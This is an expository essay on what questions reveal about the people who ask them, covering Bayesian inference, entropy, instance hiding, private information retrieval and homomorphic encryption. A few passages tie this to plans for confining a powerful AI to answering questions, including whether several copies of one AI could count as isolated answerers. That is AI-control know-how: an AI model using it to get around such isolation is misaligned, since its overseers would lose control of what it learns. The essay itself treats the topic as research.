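# What questions reveal about the people who ask them

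## Three ways a question carries information about the person asking

Asking a question gives away information about the person asking. A pharmacist who takes a call about how much paracetamol a two-year-old can have learns that the caller doesn't know the dose and probably has a small child to look after. Philosophers and linguists have long studied what people show about themselves when they ask questions, and computer scientists now measure how much a machine can work out about people from what they type. Much of the recent interest comes from AI. Companies hold enormous records of people's questions to chatbots, and some plans for keeping a very powerful AI safe would only let it answer questions, so it matters what it could learn from those questions.

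In the simplest version of the problem, an *asker*, who may be a person or an organisation, sends a question to an *answerer*, who may be a person or a machine. The answerer sees nothing of the asker except the question. The asker may send several questions in a row, but does not react to the answers, either in later questions or in any other way.

In ordinary conversation, the person asking usually reacts to the answer, and without that reaction an answerer who has misread the question stays wrong. The sociologist Schegloff (1988), in *Presequences and Indirection*, analysed a family's talk as they sat down to dinner. The mother asked her son Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ thought she knew and was about to tell him, as in "guess who", so he replied "Who." When his mother said she didn't know, Russ realised that she had wanted the answer from him, and he listed the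 people he expected to be there.

Today the answerer is often a *language model*, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, including any instructions the service's operator places before the user's words. Many models also write a *reasoning trace* while working towards the answer, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares to a scratchpad. A model's guess about who is asking sometimes appears there explicitly.

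### Choice, framing and sequence

Most obviously, a question carries information through the asker's *choice* of what to ask about. Someone who asks for a library book on contesting a will has probably had a death in the family and a disagreement after it. Omissions are informative too. A traveller who asks about visas, vaccinations and flights but never about hotels probably has somewhere to stay.

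How much a choice gives away depends on who else makes it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied the complete chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in four countries, who had also reported their age and gender. Most people's health questions were unsurprising in this respect: between 46% and 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. Questions about a dependent were rare, but in some places they were lopsided. In Nigeria they made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's, in Pakistan 9% and 4%, and in Brazil 6% and 1%. In India the figure was 3% for both. So the bare fact of asking on a dependent's behalf was a good clue to gender in Nigeria and no clue at all in India. (The participants were paid crowdworkers, not a representative sample, and the women behind the gap were mostly aged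 26 to 35, so the clue is partly one to age.)

*Framing* is how the asker words the question, including its vocabulary, amount of detail, and assumptions. "My little one's burning up, how much paracetamol can she have?" and "Paracetamol PO q6h, 12 kg, max dose?" are on the same topic, but the second uses clinical shorthand for "by mouth, every six hours", and most people would picture a different person typing it. Grammar can also show what the asker believes. A person who asks "The pharmacy's open on Sundays, isn't it?" already thinks that it is.

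A question's *presupposition* is what it takes for granted. *One Kind of Asking*, by the philosopher Whitcomb (2017), gives the example "Am I the only vegetarian at the table?", which only a vegetarian can sincerely ask, though the asker never states that they are one. For *Pregnant Questions* (2023), a study of maternal-health questions, five experts wrote out the beliefs, true or false, that a patient asking each question might hold. Some of these beliefs were clear from the wording, but others took medical knowledge or experience to spot. The same question therefore reveals more to an expert than to a casual reader, and it may also reveal more to a machine trained on most of the medical literature.

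*Sequence* is the order in which someone asks questions. Someone who asks what a chickenpox rash looks like, and then whether chickenpox is dangerous in pregnancy, has quite possibly just seen a rash. If the questions come in the opposite order, it seems more likely that the person was already worried and is now learning what to watch for. People also use single questions to lead up to something else. Schegloff points out that listeners hear "Are you doing anything?" as leading up to an invitation, and answer according to whether they want to be invited. Because a single question can reveal little, an asker can try to hide a revealing request by splitting it into several dull ones, and only an answerer who considers them together will notice.

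### Traits, aims, knowledge and situation

An answerer can try to infer different kinds of things from these carriers. Most privacy research measures *traits*, which are lasting facts about a person, such as age, gender, country and occupation.

*Aims* are what the asker wants the answer for. Anthropic asks Claude to distinguish a user's immediate desire from their final goal. Someone who wants one bug fixed, for example, presumably wants the whole program to work. Whether an answer is safe to give also depends on the asker's aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, describes a thought experiment in which 1,000 different users send the same message, asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of them are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant if the message asks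 for detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because a different group of people would plausibly send it, even though the chemistry is much the same.

*State of knowledge* is what the asker knows and doesn't know. Whitcomb argues that the rule for ordinary inquiry is to ask only if you don't know the answer. Listeners assume that speakers are following this rule, so anyone who asks a question presents themselves as ignorant of the answer. In one of his examples, a professor exploits this assumption to stay off a committee that needs someone who knows psychometrics. The professor has studied the subject for years but asks the dean, "What's psychometrics?" Ignorance is usually safe to infer from a question, but it is also easy to fake. A question shows some knowledge too, since someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug has at least heard of the drug.

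*Situation* covers the circumstances of the question, including whether it is a test. The rule about ignorance does not hold for tests. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, proposes two conditions for a proper exam question: the asker has access to the answer, and does not yet *officially* know whether the other person knows it. "Access" covers a quiz-show host who may not know when Caesar crossed the Rubicon but has the date written on a card. "Officially" covers a teacher who heard a pupil give the right answer in class last week but must ask again in the exam so that the answer goes on record.

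A curious friend and a history teacher can ask about the Rubicon in exactly the same words. An answerer who mistakes the teacher for the friend gets the asker's knowledge backwards, so the guess about the situation has to come before the guess about knowledge. Often there are clues. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts the questions that patients ask, which tend to be short, open-ended and missing important facts, with medical exam questions, which are long and technical, contain everything needed and have one right answer. Real life seldom supplies all the relevant facts and no others. (When a language model recognises that a prompt is a test, researchers call it *evaluation awareness*.)

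### What the asker states and what the answerer works out

"I'm a children's nurse" is *explicit disclosure*, because the asker states a fact about themselves. If the asker only writes "PO q6h" and the answerer concludes that this is a nurse, that is *attribute inference*. In practice, people draw the line between the two in different places. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) includes instructions for a model that sorts health professionals from laypeople. The instructions list the phrase "my patient" as an explicit cue, alongside outright statements such as being a doctor, and list requests for professional tasks like medical billing separately. Strictly speaking, "my patient" is still only grounds for an inference, though very good grounds, because a vet might also write it.

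Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, use a finer scale. They distinguish messages that state or confirm the value of an attribute from messages that only make some values substantially more likely than others. They then label what the message gives as the value itself, a range or a cue. For age, "I'm 34" would be a value, "I'm in my thirties" a range, and a remark about a twenty-year school reunion a cue. In their simulated conversations, in which a language model played the user, refusals to answer also carried information. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than insured ones did, and after a refusal the answering model's next guess shifted towards "not covered" by 33 percentage points.

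People's explicit statements about themselves can also be false, because people misremember and lie. Some claim to be doctors because they think it will get them a better answer. Anthropic notes that Claude typically can't verify such claims, but that they can still make a harmless or a harmful reading of a request more likely. A stated fact is one more piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how often people say such a thing when it is false.

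The distinction matters most to anyone who hopes to protect askers by deleting what they say about themselves. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages containing explicit self-descriptions from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users and gave the rest to a language model, which still inferred users' country, gender and age bracket much more accurately than the baselines. Those histories were long, but a single conversation can also reveal a lot. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation, though a single question will usually reveal much less.

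### Bayes' rule and the child's dose

All of these inferences have the same structure, and Bayes' rule describes it. The answerer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each kind of asker before taking the new evidence into account. For each kind of asker there is also a *likelihood*, the probability that such a person would produce this evidence. Multiply the two for every kind of asker, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. The outcome is the *posterior*, the probability of each kind of asker given the evidence. In symbols, with H for a hypothesis about the asker and E for the evidence:

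P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

Suppose that 70% of the people who send a service the question about a child's drug dose are parents, 25% are nurses and 5% are somebody else, and that the message uses clinical shorthand. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Asker | Prior | Chance of using shorthand | Prior × chance | Posterior |
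|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 70% | 1% | 0.007 | about 8% |
| Nurse | 25% | 30% | 0.075 | about 90% |
| Other | 5% | 2% | 0.001 | about 1% |

The third column of numbers adds up to 0.083, and the nurse's share is 0.075, or about 90%. Shorthand is strong evidence that the person asking is a nurse because a nurse is 30 times as likely to use it as a parent is, even though most nurses in this example don't use it.

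It's tempting to think that the medical topic gave the nurse away, but the topic was already in the priors. They describe people who ask about a child's dose, and on that basis alone a parent was the best guess by a wide margin. Keep the topic and take away the shorthand, and the same arithmetic gives about 76% for a parent and 19% for a nurse, not far from where the answerer started. The wording did nearly all the work. (Information theory measures the size of such shifts in bits.)

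A model's guess about who is asking can affect the advice it gives. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health advice, models recommended consulting a professional in 99.1% of their replies to caregivers asking about medication and 57.7% of their replies to clinicians. A parent whom a model mistakes for a nurse may well not get that advice.

The mistake is easy to make because the rule is only as accurate as the numbers put into it. Suppose the service is actually an app for new parents, where 98% of the people asking are parents, 1% are nurses and 1% are others. Someone who uses the shorthand then has about a 23% chance of being a nurse. An answerer still using the old priors will be 90% sure that this person is a nurse, and will usually be wrong.

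Inaccurate likelihoods cause similar errors. If parents of chronically ill children pick up jargon from hospital letters, 10% of parents might use shorthand instead of 1%. With the original priors, the probability that the asker is a nurse then falls from 90% to about 51%. There is some evidence that laypeople borrow expert wording. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of people using chatbots for health information, reports that some of its 15 participants tried to match their phrasing to sources they trusted, expecting a more accurate answer, while three deliberately kept to everyday language.

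A likelihood can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Suppose an answerer with no idea of the asker's gender received one of the questions about dependents and relied on the Nigerian figures of 11% and 1%. The answerer would put the probability that the asker was a woman at about 92%. This would be reasonable for a Nigerian user in that sample, but for an Indian user the question carries no information about gender, so the answerer should have stayed at 50%.

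A stereotype is a likelihood of this kind applied far too widely. Zaman and Garimella found that the language model in their study treated technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It classified half of the women as men, got the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users wrong, often labelling them American or British, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. More text doesn't necessarily fix this. If a model treats every programming question as further evidence that the user is a man, each one a woman asks raises the probability it assigns to her being a man.

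## How much a question must reveal, and how much can be hidden from the one who answers

Bayes' rule shows how one message changes an answerer's guess about the asker. A unit of measurement helps us compare messages and ask whether an asker could have revealed less. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures uncertainty in *bits*. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an answerer who gains one bit about the asker has roughly halved the number of people the asker could be.

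### Entropy and mutual information

Let U stand for the asker, or for some fact about the asker such as their occupation, and let Q stand for the question. The *entropy* of U is the answerer's average uncertainty before the question arrives:

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

Here p(u) is the prior probability of each kind of asker u, and the sum runs over all the kinds. Eight equally likely kinds of asker give an entropy of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The people who asked about a child's dose in the earlier example were 70% parents, 25% nurses and 5% others, which gives about 1.08 bits. This is lower than the 1.58 bits for three equally likely kinds because "parent" was already a decent guess.

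*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which seeing the question reduces that uncertainty:

I(U;Q) = H(U) − H(U|Q)

H(U|Q) is the average uncertainty that remains once the answerer has seen the question. Suppose the answerer only notices whether the message uses clinical shorthand, which about 8% of messages do. The answerer has 0.51 bits of uncertainty left after a message with shorthand and 0.99 bits after one without. The weighted average is 0.95 bits, so noticing whether a message uses shorthand reduces the answerer's uncertainty by only about 0.13 bits on average.

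The mutual information is this small because it is an average over all the messages people send. Shorthand raises the probability that the sender is a nurse from 25% to 90%, but 92% of messages contain none and hardly change the guess.

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(U;Q) also equals H(Q) − H(Q|U), the uncertainty about the question minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the asker. H(Q|U) is never negative, so I(U;Q) can't exceed H(Q). H(Q) is largest when every question on the list is equally likely, when it equals log₂ k for a list of k questions. A question from a list of two therefore reveals at most 1 bit about the asker, one from a list of eight at most 3 bits, and one from a list of 100 at most about 6.6 bits. In the dose example, H(Q) is 0.41 bits, above the 0.13 bits that the shorthand reveals.

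This limit applies to the average amount a message reveals, and a single message can reveal much more. Suppose a helpline has two buttons, and only one person in the world would ever press the second. Almost all calls come through the first button, so the average amount revealed is close to zero, but a call through the second tells whoever answers exactly who is calling.

The limit can also be far higher than the amount a question reveals. Someone who rolls an eight-sided die to choose from a list of eight questions sends a message with 3 bits of entropy but reveals nothing about themselves, because the odds are the same for every asker. The hiding schemes below all use this gap between how unpredictable a message is and how much it depends on the sender.

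The limit hardly matters for free text. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-letter question has about 100 bits of entropy. Most of that has little to do with who is asking, but the rest can still reveal a lot about them.

### Thirty-three bits

There are about 8 billion people, and log₂ of 8 billion is 32.9, so an answerer who starts with no idea who is asking needs about 33 bits to single out one person. If each question revealed 3 bits that no other question had revealed, 11 questions would be enough. Each would divide the number of candidates by eight, leaving 1 billion after the first question, about 60 after nine, seven or eight after ten, and one after eleven.

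Real questions don't add up so neatly, because clues overlap. The *chain rule* takes care of this. For a sequence of n questions,

I(U; Q₁, …, Qₙ) = I(U; Q₁) + I(U; Q₂ | Q₁) + … + I(U; Qₙ | Q₁, …, Qₙ₋₁)

Each term counts only what a question adds for an answerer who has already seen the earlier ones. Writing in Icelandic narrows the possible askers to a few hundred thousand people, which reveals more than 14 bits. If the same person then asks about parking in Reykjavik, the answerer can be fairly sure that they live in Iceland. That would also reveal about 14 bits on its own, but it adds very little after a message in Icelandic. If such overlap cut every question after the first from 3 new bits to 1, the count would rise from 11 questions to 31.

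Two questions can overlap in what they reveal, but a question can also reveal more after another question than it would have alone, as when an asker splits up a request to hide it.

The answerer seldom has to pick the asker out of all humanity. If a service has a million users, 20 bits are enough to single out any one of them, and seven questions that each reveal 3 new bits would provide that. But an answerer might know that only one person alive fits all the clues and still have no record connecting those clues to a name.

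### Disguising a question

The asker could avoid revealing anything by sending every question on the list each time and ignoring all the answers but one. That is fine for a list of eight, but for longer lists computer scientists have looked for methods that take less work. One approach, called *instance hiding*, is to get an answer from a powerful answerer without revealing which question one wanted answered. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) describes the setting. The asker wants the value of a function f for some private input x but lacks the computing power to work it out. The answerer, called an *oracle*, will compute f for any input it receives. The asker turns x into a disguised input y, sends y, and works out f(x) from the reply.

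*Discrete logarithms* allow a very clean disguise, which Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1997), in *Locally Random Reductions*, use as their opening example. In arithmetic modulo 11, one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The powers of 2 then run through every number from 1 to 10:

| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
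| Remainder modulo 11 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so the logarithm of 9 is 6. Anyone can read it off the table when the modulus is this small. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the logarithm when a suitable modulus is hundreds of digits long, although raising 2 to a given power is still easy.

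Suppose the asker wants the logarithm of 9 and doesn't want the answerer to know that.

1. The asker picks a random number r from 1 to 10, say 7.
2. The asker computes 9 × 2⁷. Since 2⁷ leaves 7, this is 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves 8.
3. The asker sends 8, and the answerer replies that its logarithm is 3.
4. The asker subtracts r and gets 3 − 7 = −4. Powers of 2 repeat every ten steps, so the asker works modulo 10, where −4 is the same as 6.

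The answerer sees 8 but learns nothing about the asker's true number, 9. For any starting number, exactly one value of r would have produced 8: if the number had been 5, r would have been 9, and if it had been 1, r would have been 3. Since every r is equally likely, each starting number had a one in ten chance of producing 8, so by Bayes' rule the answerer's probabilities don't change. The message has 3.3 bits of entropy but zero mutual information with the true number, so no amount of computing power would help the answerer find it.

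The asker needs a new r each time. If they used 7 again for their next number, the answerer could divide one message by the other and learn the ratio between the two true numbers.

Even with a fresh r, the answerer learns that somebody wants a discrete logarithm to base 2, modulo 11. With a large modulus, that could be a serious clue, because some codes depend on discrete logarithms being hard to find, and a person who keeps requesting them may well be trying to break one. *Secure Circuit Evaluation* (Abadi and Feigenbaum, 1990) describes a disguise with a similar gap. The asker wants to know whether a number u is a perfect square in arithmetic modulo k. The asker multiplies u by a random square, tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the sign too, and reverses the reply if the sign was flipped. This hides u completely but not k. If k is part of somebody's published encryption key, the answerer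 knows whose key the asker is interested in.

Hiding a question stops the answerer from tailoring a lie to it, but the answerer can still lie. An asker who gets a discrete logarithm can check it by raising the base to that power, though many problems have no such check.

### The limit with a single answerer

A disguise this good almost certainly doesn't exist for the hardest problems that people most want help with.

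A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which asks whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Finding such a group may take impractically long, but checking a given list of 300 names is easy. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

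The *polynomial hierarchy* arranges harder kinds of problem in levels above these. A typical first-level problem has the form "is there an X such that…?", a second-level problem "is there an X such that, for every Y…?", and a third-level problem "is there an X such that, for every Y, there is a Z…?" Most researchers expect every level to contain problems that the level below does not. If the levels stop getting harder at some point, the hierarchy *collapses* there.

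Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that if f is NP-hard, an asker limited to polynomial time and a single oracle can't learn f(x) while hiding everything about x except its size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The collapse would be to the third level, according to Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues (2017) in *Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation*. Beaver and colleagues note that the theorem already allows the asker to toss coins and have a long conversation with the oracle, so neither helps.

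The discrete logarithm helps show why this is true. Suppose someone publishes the fact that the logarithm of 8 is 3. An asker could have sent 8 starting from any of the ten numbers, so this one solved case can be used to verify the logarithm of any of them. For example, giving a doubter r = 9 is enough to prove that the logarithm of 5 is 4. The doubter can check that 5 × 2⁹ is 8 modulo 11, and that 3 − 9 is 4 modulo 10.

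The same trick works for any perfect disguise. One recorded conversation serves as a crib for every question of that size, and the asker's random choices become a short proof of the answer, whether it is yes or no. (If the scheme sometimes gives wrong answers, the proof needs more care.) But for NP-hard problems, nobody knows how to give short proofs of "no". You can prove that 300 mutual friends exist by listing them, but proving that they don't seems to require checking an enormous number of groups. If short proofs of "no" always existed, even ones that relied on a crib, the hierarchy would collapse.

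The theorem's original proof breaks down if the disguise is even slightly imperfect, so for a long time nobody could rule out that a tiny leak would get around it. Mu and Vasudevan closed much of this gap in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*. They found that schemes in which the answerer must also prove its answer is right still can't handle NP-hard problems when a negligible leak is allowed, again unless the hierarchy collapses.

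The condition about the hierarchy was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI settled many old problems in the field. A proof that the hierarchy never collapses would also prove that P and NP are different, because if they were equal, every level would shrink to P. Fortnow, writing on 3 December, treats P versus NP as unsolved and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks a proof that they differ could come at any time. He had lowered his confidence that they differ from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow the best methods for some NP-hard problems must be. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies proved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture.

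Such a proof would not settle the matter for instance hiding, since the hierarchy could still collapse at the third level even if P and NP differ. If P and NP were equal, and the asker had a method fast enough to use, they could solve problems like the one about the 300 friends without asking anyone.

*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that almost all yes-or-no functions have no single-oracle scheme that hides everything but the size of the input. The proof uses a counting argument. A function with a hiding scheme must have a fairly short description, but the full table of answers for inputs of just 30 bits has about a billion entries, and almost no table of that length can be described much more briefly than by writing it out.

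The theorem rules out hiding everything except the question's size from a single answerer. But an asker who reveals a little more, such as the modulus k above, can sometimes still hide the part that matters.

### Several answerers who can't talk to each other

Using more than one oracle changes how much the asker can hide. *InstaHide* (2020) gives the simplest case, where f multiplies its input by a fixed number that the asker doesn't know. To find f(x), the asker picks a random r, asks one oracle for f(x + r) and another for f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each oracle sees only one random number, so neither can work out x alone. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, suppose the multiplier is 5, x is 4 and r is 9. The first oracle receives 4 + 9 = 13, which is 2, and returns 10. The second receives 9 and returns 45, which is 1. The difference is 9, which equals 5 × 4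 modulo 11.

A cleverer version works for every yes-or-no function, however hard. Suppose the asker has two private numbers, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and wants to know whether both are 1. The asker could work this out alone, but the steps are the same for functions the asker could never compute. Multiplying the two numbers gives the answer, so the function can be written as the polynomial x₁ × x₂. Every yes-or-no function can be written as a polynomial, which also gives values for inputs other than 0 and 1.

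Say both facts are true, so the private input is the point (1, 1). Working modulo 11, the asker picks a random direction, say (3, 5), and takes one, two and three steps from the private point. This gives (4, 6), (7, 0) and (10, 5). Each helper receives one of these points and multiplies its two numbers together:

| Helper | Point received | Reply modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 6) | 2 |
| B | (7, 0) | 0 |
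| C | (10, 5) | 6 |

The replies follow a quadratic curve along the line, and three points determine a quadratic. The asker calculates the curve's value at zero steps with the formula 3 × A − 3 × B + C and gets 6 − 0 + 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so both facts are true. Whatever the private facts were, each helper's point was equally likely to be any of the 121 possible pairs.

If helpers A and B compared notes, they could undo the hiding at once by drawing a line through their points and following it back one step to (1, 1). *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) therefore requires the helpers to be physically separate. This requirement is a problem for plans to isolate an AI, because it is unclear whether several copies of one AI could ever count as separate.

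For an input of n bits, the method above needs n + 1 helpers. Beaver and colleagues later reduced this to n divided by any chosen multiple of log n. The number also depends on how far the asker trusts the helpers not to communicate with each other. According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), two helpers are enough for any yes-or-no function if they never communicate, and n are enough if they can plan together beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

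### Looking something up in private

Database servers, unlike the theoretical oracle that can compute any function, are in common use. In 1995 Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan introduced *private information retrieval*, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one it is.

Suppose two servers hold identical copies of a table of eight diseases, with a 1 next to each disease that runs in families and a 0 next to each that doesn't. The entries are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and the asker wants to know the fifth.

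1. The asker tosses a coin for each of the eight entries and writes down the ones that come up heads, say 1, 3 and 4.
2. The asker sends this set to the first server. To the second server the asker sends the same set with entry 5 switched: added if it was missing, removed if it was there. Here that makes 1, 3, 4 and 5.
3. Each server adds up the entries in its set and replies "odd" or "even". The first server's total is 3, so it replies "odd". The second server's total is 4, so it replies "even".
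4. The two sets differ only in entry 5. The replies differ, so entry 5 must be a 1, and the disease runs in families.

The first server has received the result of eight fair coin tosses. The second has too, because switching heads and tails on a fair coin leaves it fair. Each set alone has zero mutual information with the entry the asker wanted, but the two together reveal it completely. In terms of the chain rule, this is the opposite extreme from the Icelandic parking question.

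In this simple form the asker has to send one bit for every entry in the table, which is no better than downloading it. Chor and colleagues found a two-server method whose traffic grows only with the cube root of the number of entries, so a table a thousand times longer needs about ten times the traffic. They also showed that if there is only one server and it must learn nothing, however much computing power it has, the total traffic has to be at least as large as the table.

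Whoever runs the servers can still tell that somebody consulted a table of diseases, and probably when and from which network address. That may be enough to reveal a health worry the person wanted to keep private.

### Computing on encrypted questions

It is hard to find two companies that hold the same data and will never share the questions they receive with each other. *Fully homomorphic encryption* needs only one answerer. The asker encrypts the question, and the answerer computes on it without decrypting it, producing an encrypted answer that only the asker can read. Aaronson and colleagues credit Gentry with the first such scheme, from 2009.

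A toy version of a later scheme, which van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010, shows how this is possible. The asker's secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the asker adds a small random even number, the *noise*, and a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 4,040 = 4,047, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 2,525 = 2,529. To decrypt, the asker divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0). The remainders here are 7 and 4.

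Now the answerer, who doesn't know the key, multiplies the two encrypted numbers. The asker divides the result by 101 and finds a remainder of 7 × 4 = 28. This is even, so the answer is 0, which is correct because 1 × 0 = 0. If the answerer adds the encrypted numbers instead, the remainder is 7 + 4 = 11, which is odd, so the answer is 1, matching 1 + 0 = 1. Computers can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications of bits, so in principle the answerer can run any program this way.

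Multiplying encrypted numbers increases the noise, which can eventually make the answer decrypt incorrectly. If the answerer multiplies by the encrypted 1 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196. But that is more than 101, so the asker sees 95, which is odd, and decrypts a 1 where there should be a 0. Real schemes use far larger numbers, and Gentry found a way to refresh an encrypted number before the noise grows too large. Refreshing takes a lot of computation, and long calculations need it repeatedly.

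Homomorphic encryption handles NP-hard functions as well as any others. This is consistent with the theorem about a single oracle because, as Aaronson and colleagues explain, the two use different standards of secrecy. The theorem requires *information-theoretic* secrecy, in which even an answerer with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the question from the messages. Homomorphic encryption offers *computational* secrecy, which relies on the time it would take to extract the question. In the usual public-key schemes, the encrypted message and the published key together determine the question completely, so the mutual information is as high as if the asker had sent the question in plain text.

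Abadi and Feigenbaum distinguish "hiding" from "encryption" for this reason, and they discuss when hiding, the stronger of the two, is worth having. One reason is that the players may differ in power, so an asker might want to assume that some of them can break codes. It is natural to assume this of a very capable AI. Another reason is that some secrets last longer than others. A question about tomorrow's meeting no longer matters by the time anyone cracks it, but a question that reveals a genetic disease will still be sensitive decades later, and the answerer can keep the encrypted message indefinitely.

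Running a language model under encryption takes a great deal of computation. The model does an enormous number of multiplications for every word, and engineers have to approximate the operations that don't reduce easily to adding and multiplying. Encryption also rules out shortcuts, such as stopping early when the input is simple, because the program can't read the input.

Suppose one encrypted pass through a small language model, with 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), takes ten minutes on a single graphics processor. A chatbot makes roughly one pass for every word it writes. If better methods made this a hundred times faster, and the time grew in proportion to the size of the model, a model with 100 billion parameters would still take about an hour and a half per word on the same processor. Using more processors would reduce the time but cost more money.

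### Questions in ordinary language

The disguises in this section that take little computation all depend on arithmetic. Multiplying 9 by a random power of 2 gives another number, and the asker can use that number's logarithm to work out the logarithm of 9. Nobody knows a random operation that turns "How much paracetamol can a two-year-old have?" into an unrelated question whose answer would let the asker work out the dose.

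Using several answerers doesn't solve this. The polynomial method works in principle for any yes-or-no function, including "does the reply to this message recommend seeing a doctor?" But the answerers would have to evaluate the function's polynomial at points like (4, 6), where the numbers no longer stand for true or false, and a language model can't be run on a message whose first bit is 4. In general, the only way to calculate the value is to add up one term for every possible message of that length. At eight bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-character messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

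Private information retrieval needs a numbered list. A health service could number the answers to its thousand most common questions, and people could then look up number 412 without the service learning which answer they chose. But they would have to leave out the details particular to their case, such as a child's weight or the other medicine she is taking.

Homomorphic encryption can handle free text because it relies on the structure of the model's calculations, not on any structure in the question. But Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan point out in *Structure vs. Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* that schemes like this rest on hard, highly structured mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), and that this structure may also help an attacker. The method also works only when a program answers the question, because a human answerer,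 such as a pharmacist, has to read it.

An asker who writes in plain words can still reword the message to remove some clues about themselves, but the answerer needs others. For example, the safe dose of a medicine for a two-year-old depends on the child's age, which is also the reason to think that a parent is asking.

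## What people infer from one another's questions

People often need to know why someone is asking before they can give a useful answer, and they tend to work it out without noticing. *Why do you ask?*, by Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, begins with a real exchange in which one person asked "Are you gonna eat that?" and the other replied "Go ahead." The reply doesn't answer the literal question. The second person had evidently guessed that the first wanted the food and was too polite to ask for it.

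### What a question is for

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. He argued that conversation is cooperative. Speakers try to follow certain rules, such as being relevant and saying only what they have evidence for, and listeners rely on them to do so. Listeners also expect people who ask questions to have evidence for what their questions presuppose. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) gives the example of a judge who asks a boy called Maxwell why he assaulted his teacher. The question presupposes that he did, and anyone who trusts the judge to have evidence will conclude that Maxwell is dangerous.

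The rule about relevance is vague until we know what a question should be relevant to. According to van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, it should be relevant to a decision that the asker has to make. Such a decision has three parts: the actions the asker is considering, how likely the asker thinks each state of the world is, and how good each action would be in each state. The value of a question Q is how much better the asker can expect to do by waiting for the answer:

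value of Q = Σ P(q) × (best expected result after learning q) − (best expected result now)

The sum runs over the possible answers q. In one of van Rooy's examples, the asker wants an Italian newspaper and can walk either to the station or to the palace. Suppose it is equally likely that only the station sells them, that only the palace does, or that both do. Suppose also that a newspaper is worth 1 and a wasted walk is worth 0. Whichever way the asker walks, they have a two in three chance of finding a newspaper, so the best expected result without asking is 2/3.

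If they ask "Does the station sell them?", they can go to the station after a yes and to the palace after a no. This raises their chance of getting a newspaper from 2/3 to 1, so the question is worth 1/3. If they ask "Do both places sell them?", a yes guarantees a newspaper, but a no leaves them with a 50% chance wherever they go. Their overall chance is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as without asking, so the question is worth nothing.

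A listener can work backward from a question to the reason for asking it. Someone who asks whether both places sell Italian newspapers probably wants more than something to read. They might deliver newspapers for a living.

Van Rooy mostly reasons in the other direction, from a decision that the listener already knows about to what the question means. He borrows an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, in which someone asks Jill whether she knows where she is, and she says "Helsinki." That's good enough for a flight attendant when Jill is about to step off a plane, but it would worry a taxi driver about to drop her off. The flight attendant and the driver use the same words, so Jill can only tell how precise to be if she knows what depends on her answer. Someone who sees only the question has to infer from it what depends on the answer.

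### Working back from a question to a goal

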